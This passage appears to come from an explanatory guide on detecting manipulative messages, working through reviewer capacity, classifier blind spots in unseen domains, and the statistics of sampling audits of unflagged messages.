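If the reviewers recognise 120 of their 150 manipulative messages and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 harmless ones, the service issues warnings for 370 manipulative and 195 harmless messages. Recall is 74% and precision is 65%. At two minutes a message, the 1,050 reviews take 35 hours a day, so how wide the middle band can be depends largely on how many reviewers are available.

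This design assumes that the classifier gives middling scores to messages it can't judge. In an unseen domain, it may give them low scores instead. In the worst case, all 100 manipulative messages in the bottom row are about housing, and they are the only manipulative housing messages that day. Reviewers then see none of them, and recall on housing is zero.

The service can reduce this risk by also selecting messages for review by criteria other than the score. With a TF-IDF classifier, it could select messages in which a large share of the words never appeared in the training texts, or messages on subjects for which nobody has tested the threshold. A language model could screen these messages first, so that people review only the ones it flags as suspicious. Recipients' complaints should go to the reviewers whatever the score.

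### Checking the system while it runs

The service can track the share of messages that match nothing on the list, since a rise may mean that manipulators have changed their wording. But this share barely changes when measured across all traffic. If 1 message in 200 is manipulative and the list's recall drops from 90% to 8%, the share without a match rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A guard model's daily total of flags also barely changes when the model starts to miss more.

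The share of confirmed manipulative messages that match nothing on the list would jump from 10% to 92%. A few dozen confirmed cases would reveal the change, provided they reached reviewers by some route other than the list. Complaints are one such route, but victims who never notice the manipulation don't complain.

To look for those cases, the service can have people read a random sample of the messages it delivered without a warning. If a share *p* of all such messages is manipulative, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 messages and *p* at 1%, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the readers find no manipulation in 300 messages, the service can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. For any sample size *n* with no manipulation found, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

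A 1% limit would still allow nearly 1,000 manipulative messages a day among the 98,550 low-scoring messages in the example, compared with the 370 that the service catches. The true number was 100, or about 0.1%, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them 74% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 messages without finding any manipulation. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise all the manipulation they read. If they recognise only 80% of it, the limit from 300 messages rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

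Sampling by subject makes the audit much more sensitive. If housing accounts for 2% of the low-scoring messages, a general sample of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six are harmless, up to 39% of housing messages could be manipulative. If all 100 missed messages concern housing, they make up about 5% of the low-scoring housing messages, and a sample of 60 from that subject has a 95% chance of including at least one.

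The service can audit its detector only on subjects it already knows to check. Like the hotline's estimate of unlisted scams, an October audit describes only the messages it sampled from. If manipulators turn to housing in November, the October audit can't show how many of their messages the detector will catch.

Regular audits of unflagged messages can shorten the time before someone notices a new kind of manipulation. If it makes up 0.1% of those messages, a random sample of 300 a week has about a 26% chance of including an example in any given week, and about a 95% chance of including at least one within ten weeks.
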